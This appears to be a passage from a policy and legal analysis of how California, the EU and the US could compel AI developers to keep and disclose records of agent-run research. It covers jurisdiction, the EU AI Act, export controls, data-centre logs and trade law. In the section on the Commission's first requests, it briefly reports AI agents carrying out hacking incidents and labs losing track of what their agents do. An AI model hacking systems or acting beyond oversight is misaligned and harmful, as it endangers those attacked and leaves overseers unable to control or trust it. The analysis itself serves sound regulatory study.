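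California's courts must also have jurisdiction over the company. A company based in California can be sued there over almost anything, but one that has moved away can generally be sued there only over matters connected with its activities in the state. If it still sells its chatbot to Californians, the attorney general could probably sue over a missing public framework. A missing summary about a research model kept entirely in Texas would be harder to connect to those sales.

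Moving the headquarters out of California might weaken the state's claim to the information that matters most for automated research, while leaving its claim to product information mostly intact. To escape the state's rules completely, the developer would also have to stop selling to Californians and close its offices there. For a company whose staff and customers are concentrated in the state, that would cost far more than writing a framework and four summaries a year.

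The company would then face similar laws elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states and across the country. This argument is convincing for models on sale. A developer could still keep a research model out of New York and Illinois, but Illinois's framework and summary duties, like California's, are not expressly limited to models in the state.

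### Pigs and the limits of state power

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this inference the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer could use it to challenge a state law that controls research carried out elsewhere.

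The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of changing barns fell on farmers in other states. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

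The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule, because many ordinary state laws affect conduct elsewhere and California treated its own farmers the same as those in other states. The justices were divided over whether the burden on interstate trade was excessive. The farmers lost five to four, and the dissenters would have let them try to prove that it was.

The ruling helps a state that wants records about models sold there. The state can make documentation of a model's training a condition of sale, much as it can require a minimum pen size for pigs whose pork is sold there, and the developer can avoid the condition by selling elsewhere. The ruling helps California less with a research model that nobody sells, because SB 53's internal-use duties do not depend on a sale.

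In *Ross*, the Court also distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law on company takeovers that could apply even when no shareholder lived in Illinois. The Court described that law as directly regulating transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. SB 53 would be in a similar position if California tried to enforce it against a Texan laboratory with no Californian staff, customers or offices. A laboratory with its headquarters in San Francisco, where California needs the law most, would have a much weaker challenge.

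For companies between these extremes, a court might weigh the burden against the local benefit. California could argue that a cyberattack by a model in Texas can shut down a hospital in Los Angeles, and that a quarterly summary takes very little effort to write. The argument would be harder to make for a rule requiring a human account of every experiment. In the earlier example with faster agents, the reading needed for such accounts cut the number of research cycles by about 53%. A state that imposed such a burden on laboratories across the country would need good evidence that the records prevented harm to its own residents.

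MultiState suggests that New York's geographic limit could protect the RAISE Act from a challenge of this kind, but the limit also means the law no longer covers some unreleased models. California chose wider wording for SB 53, which puts the law at greater risk in court. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom spoke of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders" when he signed it. A challenger might quote those words, but Newsom was describing the law as a blueprint for other states to copy, which is legal.

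### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

Congress could remove these laws more simply, because a valid federal statute overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. A company with government work could therefore gain a narrower exemption without a new statute.

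As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the three state acts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

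An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit can still lead a state to change one. Colorado's AI Act is an example, though it dealt with a different subject from SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Justice Department and xAI both sued over the act, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

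In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicted with federal regulation. The privacy group replied that the FTC has no power to override state law. The FTC's theory also fits SB 53 poorly, because no federal scheme yet governs how AI companies assess catastrophic risk.

The most serious threat to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on July 23, 2026. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the bill as covering only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI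 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the sponsors' June draft had proposed pre-empting state laws for three years.

A state duty to explain every AI experiment would very likely be a new obligation about risk transparency, so the bill as introduced could have blocked it. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. A strict legibility mandate might then be legal, depending on whether requiring developers to keep research records is judged to protect people better than the federal rules do. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

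The case for one national rule is strongest where state laws conflict. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warned that inconsistent rules could drive some services out of states where compliance is too difficult and would be especially costly for smaller businesses. The frontier laws are a weak example because the three states copied most of each other's wording and limited their main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

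At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said that three years is "a lifetime in AI". For automated research, this is a strong objection to a temporary ban on new state rules. By Anthropic's measure, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in about six months. If Congress blocked new state duties for three years and set weak ones itself, agents could be doing most of the research before any state could require a record of it. Fiefia accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association took a similar view of national and international risks on November 22, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

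The November elections made broad pre-emption less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. But Trump can veto a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. If neither side gives way, state laws such as California's will stay in force, and developers won't know whether Congress will later override them.

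## Obtaining and checking records held in another country

The EU can require an American company to document how it trains its models, but the company may keep those records on a server in Texas, where European officials have no authority. International law lets a state make some rules about conduct abroad, but the state can't enforce them on another state's territory without that state's permission. The EU therefore has to get the company to hand the records over.

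Suppose the California laboratory now sells its successor model in Europe. According to the technical file, the laboratory changed the training data to reduce arithmetic errors, as its agents recommended. The Commission doubts this was the real reason and wants to know what happened to all forty changes.

### From a request to a fine

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand a company's technical file and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The AI Office may talk to the company informally first. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The company or its EU representative must reply, and the company remains responsible if its lawyers reply for it.

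The file must give reasons for the key design choices, so the Commission could argue that it needs the agents' logs to check those reasons. That argument is good for the two changes the laboratory adopted but weaker for the thirty-eight it dropped. The Act also does not require the laboratory to keep the logs. If the laboratory deleted them before the request arrived, it can truthfully reply that it has none, and an official in Brussels would struggle to verify that reply.

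The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers did. Testers can do most of this over a network, so it matters little that the servers are in Texas.

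But this is access to a model, so the testers could give the successor ten thousand long calculations and learn how often it fails without finding out why the agents preferred one change to another. Employee-level access comes closest to providing the records, because staff who can use the model may also be able to open an archive of old experiments. However, the regulation limits access to what the evaluation needs, and the laboratory would argue that its archive is not part of the model.

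Under Article 93 the Commission can require a company to correct its documentation or reduce a serious risk. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, it can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if an infringement seems likely at first sight.

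*Article 93, EU AI Act* contains a less drastic option. If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A laboratory facing a recall could offer to keep its agents' logs, which would give the EU a right to a record that the Act doesn't otherwise require. This would only work if there were a systemic risk and the laboratory were willing to make the offer.

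Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, which also applies to a company that withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

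American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments, so the Commission would have to collect from assets in Europe. A company with European customers and subsidiaries has such assets, but one that has left the market may not.

The size of the fine also limits what the EU can demand. A developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. In the earlier invented example, documenting everything would cost a developer with fast agents about $10.6 billion a year, far more than a single fine. The Commission could fine the developer again and eventually order the model off the market, but losing that market would cost the developer only the $4 billion a year it earns in Europe. However many enforcement powers the EU adds, the most a developer stands to lose is roughly the value of access to the EU market.

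### Whether officials can visit

Neither the articles on general-purpose models nor the implementing regulation mentions entering a company's premises. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. A researcher in California could presumably decline to be interviewed, although her employer might want her to cooperate.

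The omission looks deliberate, because other EU laws do provide for searches. Competition officials can enter a company's offices in the EU and copy its files, and the laws on digital markets and online platforms give the Commission similar powers.

A search in Europe can produce records from abroad. In April 2024, under the EU's foreign subsidies law, the Commission searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. It demanded employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China. Nuctech objected that handing them over could break Chinese law. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, taking the provisional view that the Commission may ask for information held outside the EU. Nuctech lost its appeal against that refusal in March 2025.

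If the EU extended this power to AI models, officials could visit the laboratory's Paris office and ask for any records the staff there could open. The laboratory could guard against this by giving the Paris staff no access to the research archive. Officials would still need American consent to visit the archive in Texas.

### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, which was a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24, which is probably right because his firm represents model providers in the EU. He says the letters were headed "Simple request for information". In EU competition law a company may ignore a simple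 request, but under Article 91 the provider "shall" supply what the Commission asks for.

One group of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

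The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported in the summer that the two companies had told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before making them public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews article, says the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

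ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an update that Virkkunen gave in Lisbon in November. The companies had answered the first requests, and on November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. She said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

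Her last remark points to a limit on any power to demand documents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions also covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If a laboratory can't follow its own agents, it has no explanation to give a regulator, even if the regulator can fine it for that.

So foreign companies have replied despite the distance. But none of the reported questions asked for a record of individual experiments, and a company that will describe its security arrangements may resist much harder when asked for its research logs.

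It might also argue that the Act doesn't apply. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes four members of the European Parliament who say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even by his account, the Act wouldn't cover forty experiments that went as planned.

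### Who would read the records

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In the earlier example, an account of one night's experiments took a person ten hours to read and check. If one researcher's agents run every night, checking their accounts takes 3,650 hours a year, which is more than two officials working full time. The whole safety unit could check the accounts for about seventeen such researchers at one company if it did nothing else.

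Inspectors would therefore have to take samples, as auditors do. That can work if the record is complete before they choose which nights to check, and if the company doesn't know their choice in advance. An open letter that Uuk summarises asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about such things as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

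The documents may still not reveal the decisions that mattered. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that companies can present judgements as technical facts. In some capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. OpenAI disclosed this, and the choice is cautious, but the document does not identify it as a choice. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where such judgements arise and require companies to explain what they decided at each.

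This would help with the forty experiments if the list included the agents' reasons for dropping an idea. It would also take far less work than a full account of every run. But the company would still write the explanations, so somebody would have to check them against the logs.

In an October paper, the Hungarian government called for an EU "Frontier AI Safety Team" that would be present while companies develop and test models and could slow or stop dangerous ones (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). Hungary's technology minister also urged the EU to initiate an international agreement at a meeting on December 1, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

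An official in the building could ask the researcher about the thirty-eight changes the next morning, while she remembered the night's results and the logs still existed. None of the Commission's current powers is as direct. In California, however, the team would need an invitation from the laboratory and probably the tolerance of the American government. The EU could make the invitation a condition of selling in Europe, and the laboratories have already accepted part of the idea. In September, Anthropic committed to having third-party evaluators embedded in the company, though it did not promise to let a foreign government choose them.

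### How the EU got access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and held it back from general release because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the company chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners and gave another 40 organisations access. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and that agency had not been able to test it.

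Britain's AI Security Institute published its results on the Mythos model within six days of the announcement, according to Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model. Farrell says it relies entirely on the companies' goodwill, which it earned with skilled staff and useful tests. Although the EU had the AI Act, it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that this was because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos on the European market. Farrell thought the EU had options, since the Act applies from pre-training onwards to models planned for that market, but in April the Commission was still more than three months from being able to enforce anything.

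It negotiated instead. By May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without result, while OpenAI had offered access to its own new cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Late that month, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access.

Months of argument followed over what ENISA would be allowed to do. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the White House then complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos and to another Anthropic model, Fable. It later eased the restrictions, but whether foreign institutions could use Mythos remained unclear.

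On September 10, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but the agency did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute didn't get 5.1 before its release either, despite its early start with the first model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

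A developer's home government can therefore obstruct a foreign regulator even when the developer has offered to cooperate. An EU official told the news agency AFP, on condition of anonymity, that the problem could arise again. A repeat would be especially awkward under Article 92, because a company might have to choose between an EU fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it.

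The case doesn't show how that conflict would end. Anthropic and the EU were already disagreeing about the terms, so the US government didn't cause all of the delay. The American restrictions alone also don't explain why neither ENISA nor the British institute got access to 5.1. And ENISA was negotiating for access as a cybersecurity agency, whereas a formal demand would come from the Commission, backed by the threat of a fine.

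Even complete access to Mythos 5 would tell ENISA little about how Anthropic made it. ENISA would need records for that, and records can't replace testing the model to learn what it can do. A government could forbid foreigners to use a dangerous model and still let the company send Brussels a description of its training. The American government might be stricter with detailed research logs than it was with Mythos, because a good log of successful experiments might help a rival build another model, while someone who only tests the model can't easily rebuild it. Anthropic used a similar argument when it redacted METR's assessment.

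### Trade threats

A home government can also penalize a foreign jurisdiction for demanding records, without restricting access to the records themselves. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that a few weeks later the US used a G20 summit in North Carolina to urge other countries to avoid Europe's approach to AI.

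These threats follow a pattern. In April 2025, the administration urged the EU to abandon its draft Code of Practice for AI models. That December, the US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions, naming the AI developer Mistral among them. A week later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States over his role in regulating online platforms.

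The American complaint has some basis. Although the rules formally treat every company alike, American companies pay most of the fines because most of the companies large enough to face them are American.

Trade pressure sometimes works. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has a much bigger market and has been harder to pressure. It published the Code anyway, and it sent its first AI Act requests to American companies about a month after the threat over Google. Virkkunen told Axios that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns, which suggests AI safety may cause less friction than competition law.

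But threats can affect decisions that nobody announces, such as the size of a fine or whether to open a case. Commissioners might accept a trade dispute over a model that can attack hospitals, but they would find it much harder to justify exposing European cars to new tariffs over an experiment that a California laboratory abandoned.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The United States has itself sought records held abroad. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges, wherever those auditors are. Its inspectors choose some audits, question the auditors and read their working papers, which record what an auditor checked and why it accepted the company's figures. Working papers are the nearest thing in finance to a readable record of research, because outsiders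 otherwise see only the auditor's conclusion.

Dozens of countries let the inspectors in, but China refused, saying that inspections by a foreign authority would violate its sovereignty and could expose state secrets. A 2009 rule required audit papers to stay in mainland China. In 2013 China agreed to provide papers for particular investigations, but it still did not allow regular inspections.

American regulators tried to pressure the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks, which had refused to hand over papers, saying that Chinese law forbade it. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the inspectors still had no access. From March 2020, a revised Chinese law prohibited anyone in the country from giving documents about securities business to foreigners without official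 approval.

A month later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan (roughly $310 million) of sales. Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Trump signed in December 2020. Under the act, a company's shares could no longer trade in the United States if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress cut the period to two years in December 2022.

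The law penalized companies that wanted American investors rather than their auditors, who faced conflicting demands from two governments. During 2022 the SEC named more than 150 companies, including Alibaba, as being at risk. On August 26, China signed an agreement with the PCAOB that allowed its inspectors to choose any firm and any audit without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers, and interview the staff responsible. The inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive material, such as personal data.

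More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

In reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four by PwC. In each of the seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts were not necessarily false, and the PCAOB had not chosen the eight audits at random. But the firms had been signing such opinions for years, and a summary from the firms would not have revealed how weak some of those opinions were.

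### What made the audit agreement work

| Condition | Chinese audit papers | AI research records |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator controls something the companies badly want | American investors | European customers, though research may be worth more |
| The home government prefers a deal to a fight | Yes, by 2022 | Doubtful, since the US can retaliate |
| The records already exist in a standard form | Yes | No |
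| The regulator has trained inspectors | Yes, with almost two decades of practice | Only a few dozen staff in the EU's safety unit |
| Inspectors can read secrets without taking them away | Yes, in Hong Kong | Possible |

The EU partly meets the most important condition, because it can close its market to a company that refuses. But American lawmakers had more leverage. Leaving New York would have meant losing existing investors for most of the Chinese companies, and Beijing had its own reasons to avoid that while its economy was slowing. Washington has so far responded to European penalties with threats, and it has more means of retaliating than Beijing had in 2022.

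Missing records may be a bigger obstacle than American resistance. American rules required auditors to write working papers and keep them for seven years, so inspectors had records to read when they reached Hong Kong. If the US let European inspectors into the California laboratory now, they might find a one-page summary and no logs. The EU would have to require the records well before it won the right to inspect them.

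Reading rooms like the one in Hong Kong could suit AI research well. Illinois already allows a similar arrangement for its auditors. Extending it to foreign inspectors would reduce the risk of theft, although an expert can still remember a good idea after leaving the room.

China could also keep its most sensitive papers from the inspectors, because the companies that held them could withdraw their US listings. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The agreement covered the companies that remained listed. An AI laboratory can do something similar by selling one model in Europe and keeping the model that does its research at home.

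The first complete inspection came twenty years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The inspectors could wait that long because an audit in 2022 worked much as it had in 2002.

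## Rules attached to chips, data centres and agreements between states

A laboratory that uses a model to do research can keep the model out of Europe, but it can't run it without advanced chips and a data centre. A government could attach the duty to keep research records to the chips or the data centre, so that the duty applied even if the laboratory never sold anything. It could also demand records for every model that helped to build a product, or agree with other governments to require the same records everywhere.

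### How American rules reach chips made abroad

Export laws normally apply to goods that leave the country. The American foreign direct product rule also covers goods that have never been in the United States, if the manufacturer used certain American technology to make them. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* lists several versions of the rule for different technologies and destinations.

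Each version combines a test of how the manufacturer made the item with a test of where the item is going or who is involved in the sale. An item meets the first test if it comes directly from listed American technology or software, or from a factory whose major equipment does. For one group of blacklisted Chinese companies, a sale meets the second test if the seller knows that one of them is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into equipment one of them has ordered.

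Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips using American machines and design software. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China can therefore still need a licence from the US government.

The United States has repeatedly extended the foreign direct product rule. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* describes how a version aimed at Huawei became the model for a 2022 version covering Chinese organisations allegedly involved in advanced computing. Versions for Russia and Belarus had come earlier that year, less than 24 hours after Russian troops entered Ukraine. Two more, aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips, came in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. BIS has enforced the rule against Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling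 its foreign-made hard drives to Huawei.

### A records condition on chip sales

The Commerce Department could use the same method for research records by requiring a licence for the most advanced chips and granting it only if the buyer agreed to keep a readable account of its AI experiments and show it to American inspectors. The department already licenses chip sales case by case. Nvidia sells its H200 chips to China this way, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

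A condition of this kind would cover the research model as well as the product, because both need chips. It would also threaten a developer with a bigger loss than the EU can. In the earlier invented example, a developer with fast agents would rather give up its $4 billion European profit than spend about $10.6 billion a year documenting all its research. Losing its supply of new chips would threaten the research itself, which the developer values at $20 billion a year. If it had planned to double its computing power every year, and its progress were proportional to computing power, then after about 13 months without new chips it would be losing more per year than the records would have cost.

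Chip sellers are badly placed to make customers keep research records. Before Nvidia ships a chip, it can check the buyer and the destination. The research record doesn't exist until long after the sale, and Nvidia can't tell whether a customer in Malaysia wrote an honest account of thirty-eight abandoned experiments. BIS would have to inspect the customer, with the Malaysian government's permission. Its officers already visit foreign buyers to confirm that controlled goods are where they should be, but that is much simpler than checking whether a research record is honest.

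An export rule also doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, where most AI computing power is, so the laboratory's computers in Texas would be exempt. Congress could pass a separate law for domestic chip sales, but if it were willing to do that, it could just as well require the records from American developers directly.

The EU has some leverage over chips too. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. EU export law has no foreign direct product rule, but a new law could restrict chips printed on these machines to buyers that keep research records. TSMC would then have to apply a European condition to its American customers, and the US government could retaliate against ASML, which makes the machines' light sources in San Diego.

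Chips last for years, so a developer that already has enough could ignore a new condition for some time. The forty overnight experiments need only 640 chips. The more conditions a government attaches to its chips, the more reason it gives customers to look for other suppliers. Chinese developers already have that reason, and Huawei makes AI chips for them.

### What data centre logs can show

Data centre operators have information about AI research that regulators lack, because they charge customers for the computing power it uses. California's legislature tried to make use of this information in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to record the customer's business purpose, payment details and internet addresses. Governor Newsom vetoed it,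 and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes duties for data centres that would apply whatever the customer's nationality. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence. They would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed AI firms, and report customers that train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. The proposal suggests 10^24 operations as the threshold for a frontier model. The forty overnight runs together come to less than a hundredth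 of that, so the operator would have nothing to report about them. A legislature interested in research would have to ask for logs of all use by large customers.

Such logs would show who rented the chips, how many, and for how long. They would not normally show the code or the data, which customers keep private, and they could not show why the agents dropped an idea. Their value is as a check on whether the laboratory's own records are complete. If the operator bills for *H* chip-hours, and the laboratory's records describe experiments that used *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the unexplained time is

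*U* = *H* − (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …).

Each overnight run uses 16 chips for ten hours, or 160 chip-hours, so the forty runs use 6,400. If the laboratory's file describes only the two successful runs, it leaves 6,080 chip-hours, or 95% of the total, unexplained. The regulator would know that something was missing and could ask about it.

The laboratory could answer that it spent the time on something else, such as serving customers. Trager and colleagues cite a method by Yonadav Shavit that would make false answers harder. The chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and an inspector later checks whether the training the developer describes would produce them. The method could confirm what the agents ran, but not why they rejected it.

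The check depends on the operator being independent of the laboratory. Google owns much of its computing power and xAI built its own site in Memphis, so their logs would come from the company under investigation. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, but both also develop AI models, so Anthropic would have good reason to object if they had to record more about its research than the chips and hours it used.

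A government would also have to impose the duty. Texas or Malaysia could impose it on data centres in its own territory, and the United States could impose it on American cloud companies wherever they operate. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access already requires operators to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company.

The EU could make worldwide logging a condition of selling cloud services in Europe. This is one of the few ways it could get information about a laboratory that sells nothing there. The laboratory can stay out of the European market, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have data centres and thousands of business customers in Europe and could not easily leave. But the connection to Europe would be very weak, because the EU would be asking an American company about another American company's work in Texas. The American government would almost certainly object.

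### Records for every model behind a product

The EU could also continue to apply its rules when a developer sells a model, but require much more documentation. A developer selling a model in Europe would then need records for the research model that helped design it, including an account of the experiments the research model ran. The Code of Practice contains only a few questions about models used in development.

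The Commission might be able to start without new legislation. Article 53(6) of the AI Act lets it amend Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical file, as technology develops. It could add a description of any AI system that made the main design choices and the alternatives it rejected. Developers would probably challenge a larger change in court, such as a duty to document a second model that is not sold. The EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and such a duty looks like one of them.

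The rule would need a stopping point. If every model relied on three earlier ones and the rule went back three generations, a single product could need records for 40 models (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). Some of those models would belong to other companies. A small French developer that wrote its training code with Claude would need Anthropic's records, and Anthropic would be unlikely to hand them over. Limiting the rule to models that chose between designs, and to models the seller controls, would avoid most of these problems. But a laboratory could then avoid the rule by renting its research agents from a friendly company.

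The EU's deforestation regulation sets a condition of this type by requiring companies that sell coffee, cocoa and several other commodities to trace them to the plot of land where they grew. The EU has postponed the regulation more than once, partly because companies found the tracing difficult. Satellites can show whether a plot still has trees, but a finished AI model carries no reliable trace of the agents that designed its training data. A laboratory could therefore omit an agent from its documentation, and nobody testing the model would notice.

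A supply-chain rule would also have nearly the same effect as a ban on splitting research, so the developer in the earlier cost comparison would leave Europe if record-keeping slowed its research by more than about 19.5%.

### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member from treating one country's goods worse than similar goods from elsewhere. Two AI models might perform identically, yet the EU would admit one and exclude the other because paperwork about a third model was missing. An American developer could call this a trade barrier disguised as a safety rule.

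The best precedent for the EU is a United States ban on shrimp from countries whose boats did not use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. The devices made no difference to the shrimp themselves. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that conservation could justify such a ban but ruled against the way it had been applied, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The United States then made the ban more flexible and opened talks with the countries it had neglected, and in 2001 the ban survived a second challenge. So a country can set conditions on how foreign producers make a product, but it has to accept comparable methods and treat exporters evenly.

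Trager and colleagues expect AI import controls to pass the WTO's necessity test if the controls work and follow internationally agreed standards. A panel weighs how important the public interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how far it restricts trade. It then considers whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Safety from advanced AI is clearly an important interest.

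The EU would have no such standard to cite if it acted alone. The United States could also suggest less restrictive alternatives, such as testing the finished model or letting an American agency hold the records. The EU would find it hardest to show how much its measure contributes to safety. It could make a reasonable case for records of experiments on whether a model obeys its operators, but a much weaker case for records of thirty-eight failed attempts to improve arithmetic.

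A WTO ruling might settle very little, because the losing government could appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. Tariff threats would probably matter more than the legal argument.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues designed their import controls for a group of states acting together. Those states would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforce them, rather than individual companies. Each country's regulator would license AI developers, large training runs and data centres, and the organisation would check that the regulator was doing its job. Certified countries could then refuse to import AI products whose supply chains included an uncertified country, and stop exporting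 advanced chips to uncertified countries.

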